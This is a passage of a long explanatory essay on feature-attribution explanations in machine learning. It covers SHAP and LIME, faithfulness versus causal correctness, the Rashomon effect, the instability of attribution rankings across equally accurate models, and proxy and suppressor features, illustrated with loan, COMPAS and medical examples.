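# Whether accurate machine learning models agree on their reasons, and whether domain knowledge makes their explanations true

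## What an explanation of a prediction can be right or wrong about

A machine learning model predicts an outcome using a rule that a computer has fitted to past cases. Lenders use such models to estimate who will fail to repay, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. Many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to read, so a field called explainable AI studies how to explain their predictions. The most common kind of explanation is a list of the facts about a case that moved the prediction, with a number for how far each one moved it. These lists have two weaknesses, even when the model is accurate. Two equally accurate models can produce different lists for the same decision, and a fact can be at the top of a list without being a cause of the outcome.

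Suppose a bank turns down a loan applicant. It knows two things about every customer: how many payments the customer missed in the past two years, and what percentage of the credit-card limit is in use. These inputs are the model's features. Training consists of adjusting the model's weights until its scores fit a file of old loans whose outcome the bank knows. Test accuracy is the share of correct predictions on further old loans that played no part in training. Suppose too that training has produced two models with the same test accuracy, and that the bank refuses anyone who scores above 45 for risk:

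- Model A: score = 10 + 10 × missed payments + 0.25 × card use
- Model B: score = 5 + 5 × missed payments + 0.5 × card use

The average customer has missed one payment, uses 40 percent of the credit limit and scores 30 under both models. The applicant has missed three payments, uses 80 percent and scores 60 under both. If card use among the bank's customers rises by 20 percentage points with each extra missed payment, the two models give every customer the same score. Yet the applicant's score is above average mostly because of missed payments in Model A and mostly because of card use in Model B. Paying her card down to 40 percent of the limit would lower her score to 50 under Model A, which is still too high for a loan, and to 40 under Model B, which is low enough.

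*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) gives a parallel example from criminal justice, in which two models rate the same defendant high-risk. Prior convictions account for the largest share of the rating (38 percent) in XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, while age accounts for the largest share (42 percent) in logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum.

### Putting numbers on the features

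Shares like these are attributions: one number per feature for its part in a prediction. When a separate method computes them after training, they are a post-hoc explanation. The best-known kind is the SHAP value, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from the score the model would give if it knew nothing about the applicant, reveals her features one at a time and records how much the score moves at each step. Since the size of a step can depend on what came before it, the SHAP value averages over all orders:

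$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set revealed before feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only $S$ is known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, it is always one half.

For Model A, each unrevealed feature is held at its average. Revealing the missed payments first raises the score from 30 to 50, and revealing card use then raises it to 60. In the other order, card use raises the score from 30 to 40, and the missed payments raise it to 60. The missed payments therefore contribute 20 and card use contributes 10 in either order. The same steps for Model B give 10 for the missed payments and 20 for card use. The order makes no difference for any weighted sum, and a feature's SHAP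 value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average.

Order does matter in a third model, C, which gives a score of 60 to anyone with at least two missed payments *and* card use above 60 percent, and 30 to everyone else. The score rises by 30 only when the second feature is added, whichever one that is, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 15.

In all three models the attributions add up to the 30 points that separate the applicant from the average. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, and proved that only the formula above combines it with two other reasonable properties. The proof takes $v$ as given, but $v$ can be defined in several ways because an ordinary model cannot run with a feature missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main options. Interventional SHAP fills in missing features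 with values from other customers, regardless of the known features. Conditional SHAP averages only over customers who share the known values. The two methods agree when the features are independent, and generally differ otherwise.

Interventional and conditional SHAP values differ completely in the bank example. Three missed payments and 80 percent card use always occur together, so either feature alone brings the expected score to 60, and conditional SHAP gives each feature 15 points in both Model A and Model B. It would give card use 15 points even in a model that put no weight on card use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) produced this effect with real records in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a model of five-year mortality on health-survey data without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still credited body mass index because it correlates with features that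 were in the model. Following the paper's title, interventional values are usually called true to the model and conditional values true to the data.

LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the case (a text with random words deleted, say), runs the model on each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of that sum are the explanation. Input gradients are simpler and measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly while the others stay fixed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) used gradients of the class probability as explanations, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the idea to images, where the gradients form a "saliency map" showing which pixels the score is most sensitive to.

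### The model, the world and the expert

One way "20 points for missed payments" can be correct is by being faithful to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The figure is faithful to Model A, because setting the missed payments to their average lowers A's score by 20, but it is unfaithful to Model B.

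Tests of whether an explanation matches the model's behavior can disagree. Suppose an explanation of Model C's prediction lists only the missed payments. One common test, comprehensiveness, measures how far the score falls when the listed features are removed. The score falls from 60 to 30, so the explanation does well. Another, sufficiency, measures how well the score holds up when only the listed features are kept. The score again falls to 30, so the same explanation does badly. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that these two tests and a third can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the tests all use the model's behavior as their standard but treat the explanation as making different claims, and that somebody has to decide which claim matters for a given use.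 Jacovi and Goldberg add that no explanation simpler than its model can be perfectly faithful, and they prefer to measure degrees of faithfulness.

An explanation is causally correct if changing the features it lists would change the outcome, here repayment, whether or not it would change the model's score. Suppose job loss causes people to miss payments, fill up their cards and default. Then the faithful explanations of Models A and B both list symptoms of job loss. Paying down the card would get the applicant a loan under Model B without making her more likely to repay it. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations, which are causal effects only under certain assumptions about the origin of the data, and that studies rarely state these assumptions. *cc-Shapley* (2026) has a medical example in which eating carbohydrates receives a negative attribution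 for diabetes.

Finally, an explanation is plausible if a person finds it convincing. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the model's highlighted evidence with evidence that people have marked by hand. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such a comparison cannot establish faithfulness, because anyone who could judge how the model reasons would not need the explanation.

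An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME traced its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation described the model's behavior well, though the words have nothing to do with religious belief and no reader would have picked them. It was useful because this mismatch with common sense showed that the classifier was worthless despite its high test accuracy.

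An explanation can be right about causes even if it is wrong about the model and experts had no reason to expect it. Chen and colleagues provide an example from a simulation. They took gene-expression measurements from leukemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP spreads credit to correlated genes that the Lasso dropped. When a dropped gene is one of the 40, crediting it correctly identifies a cause of the simulated response but misdescribes the model, which doesn't use that gene. No biologist could have expected that gene to matter, because the 40 were picked at random.

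An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but does not reflect how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with it because they could recognize wrong answers by the nonsense highlights, but the highlights would have no connection to how the model reached its answers. A similar problem may exist in image recognition. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture, can look like a coherent explanation while having no connection to the model's decision. To test for this problem, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the saliency map changes. *Gradient based Feature Attribution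 in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, among the methods that failed this test.

That verdict is in dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the task. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The edge detector would fail the test on any task, because its output doesn't depend on the model.

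### Whose reasons people want

A model produces its predictions, so "the true reasons for a prediction" can properly refer only to what the model's output depended on. The word "Posting" really was the newsgroup classifier's reason for predicting "atheism", even though it was a bad one.

American lending law uses the phrase in this sense. A creditor that refuses a loan must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues trace the requirement partly to the aim of preventing discrimination, since a lender could otherwise state an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. In 2025 the regulator withdrew its 2022 guidance applying the duty to complex algorithms, but the duty itself remained, even after the regulation was rewritten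 in 2026. The duty does not favor one accurate model over another, so the bank could comply by citing missed payments under Model A or card use under Model B.

People often use explanations to learn about the outcome rather than the model. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. In 42.5 percent of them, the researchers took the attributions as evidence about the outcome itself, for instance about which smartphone features customers prefer. The rate was 16.1 percent in leading journals. This mistake is easy to make because "this feature raises predicted sales" and "this feature raises sales" differ by only one word.

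Researchers disagree about whether explanations should describe only the model. Chen and colleagues hold that being true to the model is best for most applications, and they tested this on real loan data. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, set them to their averages one by one, and found that the predicted odds of default fell much faster with interventional values than with conditional ones. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this preference is itself a value judgment, and that it considers the model apart from the setting where it affects people. The objection has some force against the test, which measured success by the model's own predictions and so favored the attributions closest to the model. But it doesn't make conditional values more useful to an applicant who needs a different answer from this particular bank.

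### Agreement between which explanations

When two explanations of one decision differ, a good deal depends on what changed between them. Comparing Model A with Model B under the same explanation method is a test of explanation consistency, the agreement between different models trained for the same task. If the bank instead trains the same kind of model again, from another random starting point, and the attributions move, the failure is one of explanation stability. (Usage varies: the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* reserves "stability" for similar explanations of similar cases.)

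A third comparison applies two explanation methods to the same model, Model B. Interventional SHAP ranks card use above missed payments, 20 points to 10, while the input gradient ranks missed payments first, 5 to 0.5. The gradient compares the effect of one more missed payment with that of one more percentage point of card use, whereas SHAP measures the effect of the applicant's whole distance from the average. Neither result is wrong about Model B. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

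*Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* points out that two models may reach similar predictions from different features, in which case their explanations should differ. It is therefore a mistake to treat all disagreement across models as error and prefer whichever method produces the least of it. An edge detector would score perfectly on consistency because it returns the same map for every network.

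Jacovi and Goldberg found a contrary assumption behind much of the literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. On that view, a method that explains matching models differently must be unfaithful. Whether that follows depends on whether the models match on all possible inputs or only on those observed. Models A and B match on every customer the bank has seen, but their predictions would differ for someone with three missed payments and 40 percent card use. Sarpong and Commey list a safer requirement, implementation invariance, under which models that compute the same function receive the same attributions. Models A and B compute different functions, and the members of a Rashomon set, the collection of all models whose error is within a small tolerance of the best, usually do too.

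Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that robust explanations are desirable to the extent that one is looking for real patterns in the world. A biologist looking for genes has reason to worry if the list changes with every equally accurate model. For the loan applicant, however, conditional SHAP would give identical explanations of the two models, with 15 points for each feature, and she would be unable to tell that paying down her card would get her the loan under one model but not the other.

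## Why equally accurate models rely on different features

Models A and B explained the same refusal differently because missed payments and card use rise together among the bank's customers. A model can put more weight on one feature and less on the other without changing any past customer's score, so the bank can't use its old loan records to choose between the two models. Exact trades like this are rare, but real datasets often contain several features that measure nearly the same thing, so weight can often shift between them with little change in the scores.

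### The set of good models

The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, recount that Breiman illustrated it with the importance scores of input features, which varied from one accurate model to the next. In 2019 Fisher, Rudin and Dominici made the idea precise by collecting the good models into a set:

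$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \operatorname{err}(f)-\operatorname{err}(f_0)\le\epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models under consideration, such as all weighted sums of the features, and $\operatorname{err}(f)$ is the average error of model $f$'s predictions. The reference model $f_0$ is usually the best one known, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. The average is over the whole population of cases, which nobody can observe, so researchers use the error on held-out data instead. Fisher and colleagues used the set to give each feature a range of importance instead of a single value.

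The size of the set depends on the tolerance, which researchers have to choose. Spieker and colleagues trained models to predict a car's next action from the traffic around it, and kept in the set every model that reached 95 percent of the best one's performance. All 100 of their boosted-tree models qualified, but only 32 of their 116 neural networks did.

In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues described the same freedom as a property of the training procedure. They call a procedure underspecified when many different models fit the data equally well and something incidental determines which one it produces. Often this is the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices. Models that fit equally well can behave very differently in use, as Models A and B would if the bank met a customer with three missed payments and 40 percent card use. A modeler can search the equally accurate models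 for one that also obeys an expert's rules, but an explanation of whichever model training happens to produce partly reflects the incidental factor that selected it.

### Two near-copies of one feature

The perimeter and area of a tumor carry almost the same information. Suppose three models predict a severity score from the perimeter $x_1$ and the area $x_2$, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The first model predicts $x_1$, the second predicts $x_2$, and the third predicts the average of the two. For a tumor one standard deviation above average on both measurements, all three models predict 1. Their SHAP values for perimeter and area are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½).

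The difference in accuracy between these models depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the features, which is 0 if they have no linear relationship and 1 if they are perfect copies. Suppose the true severity is the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ plus some noise. A model with weight $w$ on perimeter and $1-w$ on area then has a mean squared error that exceeds the lowest possible one by

$$2(1-\rho)\left(w-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

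When perimeter and area have a correlation of 0.99, ignoring one of them adds only 0.005 to the error, on a scale where each feature has a variance of 1. With a tolerance of 0.005, a model can therefore put all its weight on perimeter, all on area, or split it between them in any proportion. At a correlation of 0.5, the same tolerance allows only weights between 0.43 and 0.57.

How easily accurate models can rank two features differently also depends on the features' true importance. If the true weights were 0.75 for perimeter and 0.25 for area, a model would have to move a quarter of the total weight from perimeter to area to make them equal. That would add 0.00125 to the error if the features had a correlation of 0.99, and fifty times as much if the correlation were 0.5. Accurate models are therefore most likely to reverse the order of two features that are highly correlated and about equally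 important.

### One ranking for every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this kind of example into a theorem about rankings. They rank features by overall importance, for instance by the average size of a feature's SHAP values across many cases, and define three properties that a user might want:

- **Faithful:** the ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model gives $j$ the larger attribution.
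- **Stable:** the ranking is the same whichever model training produces.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem's one assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, $j$ has the larger attribution in some model and $k$ has the larger attribution in another. Under that assumption, no ranking has all three properties.

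Suppose a ranking were faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it keeps that order for every model, including one that gives $k$ the larger attribution. But to be faithful to that model, it would have to put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction.

Under the definition above, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, because a tie is unfaithful to any model that gives one of the features more credit. Completeness matters only under a looser definition, where a ranking is faithful as long as it never reverses the model's order. The same proof works for the looser definition, which Caraker and colleagues need because they later recommend ties.

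With the looser definition, a user can have any two of the three properties. Each model's own ranking is faithful and complete but changes from model to model. Alphabetical order is stable and complete, but it ranks a pair of interchangeable features wrongly for about half the models. A ranking that leaves such pairs tied is faithful and stable but incomplete.

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The core result assumes only the Rashomon property, so its significance depends mostly on what that property means. They define it as the existence of the two opposed models, without requiring either to be accurate. A separate symmetry argument shows that such models can be equally accurate. If exchanging perimeter and area would leave the statistical pattern of the data unchanged, then any model that relies on perimeter has a counterpart that relies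 on area and has exactly the same expected error. This argument applies to features that are interchangeable in their relation to the outcome, which is a stronger condition than correlation. Caraker and colleagues also argue that ordinary randomized training will produce each order half the time, but that conclusion depends on exact ties never occurring, and they describe their reasoning for this step as informal.

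### How lopsided the credit becomes

The theorem shows that the order can reverse, but not how far one feature's credit can exceed the other's. To determine that, Caraker and colleagues add assumptions about how each kind of model is built.

Their main case is gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model that XGBoost builds. Training produces a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors that the earlier ones left. Each split in a tree uses one feature, and when two features are near-copies, tiny numerical differences determine which one is used. In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads propose that the feature chosen first keeps a slight advantage in the errors that remain, so later trees tend to use it again. They tested this on simulated data with five equally important features correlated at 0.9.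 In a single model, the top feature's share of the group's credit grew steadily as they added trees. When they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results, the share stayed flat.

*The Attribution Impossibility* puts this mechanism into axioms. One axiom makes a feature's attribution proportional to the number of splits that use it. Another allows any feature in a correlated group to be the one chosen first. A third fixes the split counts in a model with $T$ trees at $T/(2-\rho^2)$ for that feature and $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$ for each of the others. Dividing one count by the other gives the ratio of their attributions:

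$$\frac{\phi_{\text{first}}}{\phi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The ratio is 1.33 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.26 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as the features approach perfect copies. The paper gives corresponding results for three other kinds of model:

| Model family | Credit of the favored feature relative to its near-copy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | $1/(1-\rho^2)$ | Each tree works on the errors of earlier trees |
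| Lasso | Infinite | Training keeps one feature and drops the other |
| Neural network | No general figure | Random starting weights favor one feature |
| Random forest | Close to 1, with an excess that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ | Trees train independently of one another |

These figures compare two features within one model, so they do not measure how much a boosted model's explanation differs from a neural network's. The Lasso entry also assumes that the Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, but in practice it often keeps several.

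The formula for boosted trees fits measurements only loosely. When Caraker and colleagues counted splits in XGBoost models at a correlation of 0.9, the ratio ranged from 1.30 to 2.49 depending on tree depth, while the formula predicts 5.26. With trees three levels deep, the ratio barely changed with correlation, rising from 1.19 at a correlation of 0.3 to 1.30 at 0.9. For trees with a single split, they get a better fit by replacing $\rho^2$ with $\alpha\rho^2$, where $\alpha$ is about 0.6. They reason that one split captures only part of a feature's information. They describe all their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions. The poor fit doesn't affect the theorem, because a feature needs only slightly more credit than its near-copy to rank above it.

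### When retraining changes the ranking

To find out how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5, and called a pair unstable if more than 10 percent of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked its two features in the less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 71 had correlated pairs and 52, or 68 percent, had at least one unstable pair. The rate was 35 percent among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent among those with 20 or more.

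The paper treats 68 percent as a lower bound because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. (It puts the chance of catching one at 60 percent in one passage and 32 percent in another.) But luck can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. A pair that reverses in 5 percent of trainings has about an 8 percent chance of reversing three or more times in 20, and a dataset with many features can have hundreds of correlated pairs. One unstable pair is enough for a dataset to be counted as unstable, so these lucky reversals probably account for some of the gap between 35 and 93 percent. For the same reason, the 68 percent can include datasets whose rankings are mostly stable.

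Changing the seed affects a model only if training involves randomness. In the survey, each tree used a random 80 percent of the rows and a random 80 percent of the features (the XGBoost settings `subsample` and `colsample_bytree`). When Caraker and colleagues set both to 100 percent, 50 models with different seeds were identical. They call 80 percent row sampling the XGBoost default, but the default for both settings is 100 percent. Their sample code changes the seed and leaves everything else at its default, so running it as printed produces 25 identical models and no unstable pairs.

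Turning off subsampling stops the ranking from changing with the seed, but it doesn't make the ranking any less arbitrary. In another experiment, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models with the same seed, each on all the rows of a different random 80 percent of the data. They found 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when XGBoost's own subsampling alone varied. A bank that retrains its model on each quarter's loans changes the data in much the same way.

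In real data, too, correlation alone is not enough to make two features swap ranks between models. In a standard breast cancer dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance was divided almost evenly across 50 models, with a flip rate of 48 percent. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but differ in importance, and they flipped only 2 percent of the time. Each model had its own split of the data into training and test sets, so these rates include some variation from the choice of test cases. With one fixed split, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435. In a set of 32,581 consumer loans, three pairs of features were correlated, including age and length of credit history at 0.86, but none of them was unstable.

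### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models independently, computing SHAP values for each, and ranking features by their average values. Averaging tends to cancel the random part of the attributions, reducing its variance in proportion to the number of models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7 percent to 3.7 percent. Resampling the cases used to explain a single model made no difference, because it leaves the model unchanged.

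Averaging over many models gave more repeatable rankings than training one very large model. The companion paper compared several ways of producing a ranking on simulated data, again at a correlation of 0.9, and scored the agreement between repeated runs, with 1 as perfect agreement. The usual practice of explaining the single best model scored 0.958, and a single model with about 15,000 trees scored 0.938. Plain averaging over models that differed only in their seeds scored about 0.98, as did an elaborate procedure that trains 200 models with varied settings and averages up to 30 accurate but dissimilar ones. On the breast cancer data, the elaborate procedure scored 0.925, plain averaging 0.862, and the single best model 0.376.

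Twenty-five models are not always enough. For worst perimeter and worst area, the flip rate was 45 percent with one model, still 45 percent with ten, and 30 percent with 25. It reached zero with 50, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models in total, which would leave just one ensemble of that size to examine. Their own formula for the number of models needed to bring flips down to 5 percent is

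$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two attributions and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies from model to model. For this pair it gives about 120.

If two features are interchangeable, $\Delta$ is zero and adding more models won't settle their order. Each new ensemble will rank one of them slightly ahead by chance. The user therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference by its standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, and report a tie if the result is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

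Averaging attributions can leave features tied. Ties may be acceptable in lending, where the alternative can be a reason that depends on the random seed. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features and trained 25 models. Among the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2 percent had a top reason that changed with the model used. The averaged attributions gave one answer per applicant, with income features tied in 12.3 percent of cases.

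The other drawback is that the average describes an ensemble, while the bank may be using only one of its models. Averaging Models A and B assigns 15 points each to the loan applicant's missed payments and card use, which hides that paying her card down to 40 percent would be enough only under Model B. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a notice naming tied factors jointly would be honest and compliant. But a lender must state the reasons behind its own model's score, and Model A's score depended mostly on one of the two factors. For a particular deployed model, they advise giving its own SHAP values with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

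The mismatch disappears if the bank deploys the ensemble. SHAP values are linear in the model's output, so the SHAP values of an averaged model are exactly the averages of its members' SHAP values. This holds for the signed values of a single case, but not for averages of absolute values, which *The Attribution Impossibility* uses in its rankings. Once the applicant had paid her card down, the average of Models A and B would give her a score of 45, just low enough for a loan. The explanation with 15 points for each feature would be faithful to the model that made the decision.

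### Keeping only what every good model supports

Another response is to keep only the comparisons on which all good models agree. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, rank one feature above another only if every model in the Rashomon set does so. This produces a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unordered. They also drop a feature if some good models give it a positive attribution and others a negative one.

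A small simulation shows how the partial order differs from averaging. It used five neural networks trained on a dataset in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, play exactly symmetric roles. Averaging gave $x_2$ an attribution of 4.65 and $x_1$ one of 3.90, which suggests that $x_2$ matters more, even though their roles are symmetric. Four of the networks put $x_2$ first, but the exception was the second most accurate. The partial order leaves the two features unranked and keeps only the conclusion on which all five networks agree, that both matter more than $x_3$.

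For simple kinds of model, the method covers the whole Rashomon set rather than a sample. With weighted sums and squared error, the set is an ellipsoid in the space of weights, and a formula gives the largest and smallest values of any attribution across it. If the difference between two attributions has the same sign across the whole set, their order is the same for every model in it. Laberge and colleagues found similar shortcuts for kernel ridge regression, a flexible curve-fitting method, and for random forests.

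Laberge and colleagues tried this on COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica had contrasted a 22-year-old Black man, who had no prior offenses and a risk score of 6, with a 54-year-old white man, who had three priors and a score of 3. The researchers fitted models to the published scores to explain the gap. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the Black man's higher score. But race lowered his score in other models whose error was within 2 percent of the best model's. In every model in the set, age contributed more to the gap than any other feature. These models imitate COMPAS with only seven features, while COMPAS itself uses 137, so the result cannot settle whether COMPAS depends on race, but it does show that a single such model would have been poor evidence of that dependence.

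Laberge and colleagues prove that a partial order never contradicts the averaged ranking, provided all the models in the average belong to the set. The partial order also has an advantage over averaging for someone facing a decision by a particular model. If the deployed model is in the set, every ordering in the partial order holds for that model. The averaged ranking also orders pairs of features on which good models differ, and the deployed model may rank some of those pairs the other way round.

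The drawback is that a single disagreeing model among a thousand is enough to remove a comparison. Laberge and colleagues defend this strictness because the disagreeing model is also good by the user's own standard, and because majority voting can produce circular rankings. The outcome depends heavily on how much extra error is tolerated, and they have no firm rule for setting that tolerance. In their house-price example, they allowed an extra error of 200 dollars, a point where a slightly larger tolerance would not have removed many more comparisons. They had also removed one feature from each strongly correlated pair beforehand, because they expected such pairs to make the disagreement worse, so the example provides little evidence about the hardest cases. They doubt that anyone can realistically estimate the full Rashomon set of a neural network.

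### A limit that applies to a single model

Both remedies deal with disagreement between models. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that applies even to a single model whose attributions never change. When the model family is moderately rich, as neural networks are, methods that are linear and "complete" can do no better than random guessing at telling a user how the model behaves. "Complete" here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It does not mean that the method ranks every pair of features. *The Attribution Impossibility* wrongly describes the result as a proof that linearity and completeness cannot coexist, though SHAP has both properties.

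A feature's attribution does not always show how changing the feature would change the score. Suppose the bank scores customers on card use alone, the average score is 30, and a customer who uses 80 percent of her limit scores 60. By completeness, the attribution for card use must be 30, the difference between her score and the average. If the score is a straight line in card use, this means that using less of the limit lowers the score. But a flexible model can give her a 60 whether its score is rising, falling or level at 80 percent card use, and the attribution is 30 in every case. Averaging over more models does not help, because averaged SHAP values are the SHAP values of an averaged model. To learn whether the customer should pay down her card, the bank has to run the model again with a lower figure for card use.

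## Why a faithful explanation can name something that is not a cause

The bank can run the model again with a lower figure for card use to see what would happen to the customer's score, but it can't learn from this whether she would become more likely to repay. Training favors anything that helps predict the outcome, including many things that don't cause it. When a model relies on one of them, a faithful explanation has to name it.

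### Predictors that are not causes

A causal diagram shows the difference. An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. Suppose that a low income makes people default on loans and also lowers their credit scores, but that the credit score itself has no effect on repayment:

credit score ← income → default

If the bank has no record of income, its model can use the credit score as a proxy, and a faithful explanation will name the credit score. De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024) discuss such a bank in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* and note that it may not mind, since its main goal is accuracy. A proxy can also hide a cause. If race affected past decisions and the data include home addresses, a model may reproduce the effect of race through the addresses alone. Race then gets no credit, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that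 the data contain no racial bias. (A model of the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, the subject of a later section, lacked soil data and so raises the same concern.)

A common cause produces a diagram of the same shape. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the classic example of ice cream and drowning:

ice cream sales ← hot weather → drownings

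A model trained only on ice cream sales will predict more drownings if someone enters a higher sales figure. Temperature, unlike income in the bank's records, is easy to add. Once the model includes it, sales contribute nothing further, and a model that learned the relationship exactly would put no weight on them. Real models learn it only approximately. Because sales and temperature rise and fall together, a model that shifts some weight from temperature to sales will be almost as accurate, and its faithful explanation will still name ice cream sales.

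The arrow can also run from the outcome to the feature:

diabetes → blood glucose

A high glucose reading is good evidence of diabetes, and a diagnostic model should rely on it. But Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, warn that treating a symptom changes the model's output but may not affect the underlying condition. The bank would have the same problem if its records included calls from debt collectors, which predict default very well because collectors call after a borrower defaults.

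With a shortcut, the connection comes from the way somebody collected the data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of X-ray scanner. This could happen if one hospital took most of the serious falls and had its own make of scanner:

scanner type ← hospital → share of patients with fractures

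The association would be real in those records, but it would vanish in a hospital that used one scanner for everybody.

### Credit for a feature that predicts nothing

The features above at least go together with the outcome. A faithful explanation can also credit a feature that has no association with the outcome at all. *cc-Shapley* has a simulation in which a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test:

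glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15 percent of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Carbohydrates and diabetes are independent. Suppose two patients each have a reading of 125. If the first skipped breakfast, her expected reading is 85 without diabetes and 125 with it, so she almost certainly has diabetes. If the second ate 100 grams of carbohydrates, her expected reading is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so she almost certainly does not, because her breakfast accounts for the high reading. For a given reading, an accurate model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes as carbohydrates rise. Carbohydrates get a negative attribution even though eating them does not prevent diabetes.

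Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature. The simplest version has an outcome $y$ that is either 1 or −1, and two features:

$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The first feature, $x_1$, is the outcome $y$ plus a disturbance $d$ that is unrelated to $y$, and the second, $x_2$, is $d$ alone. The model $x_1-x_2$ predicts $y$ perfectly because the disturbance cancels. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the features look equally important, although $x_2$ on its own is useless for predicting $y$.

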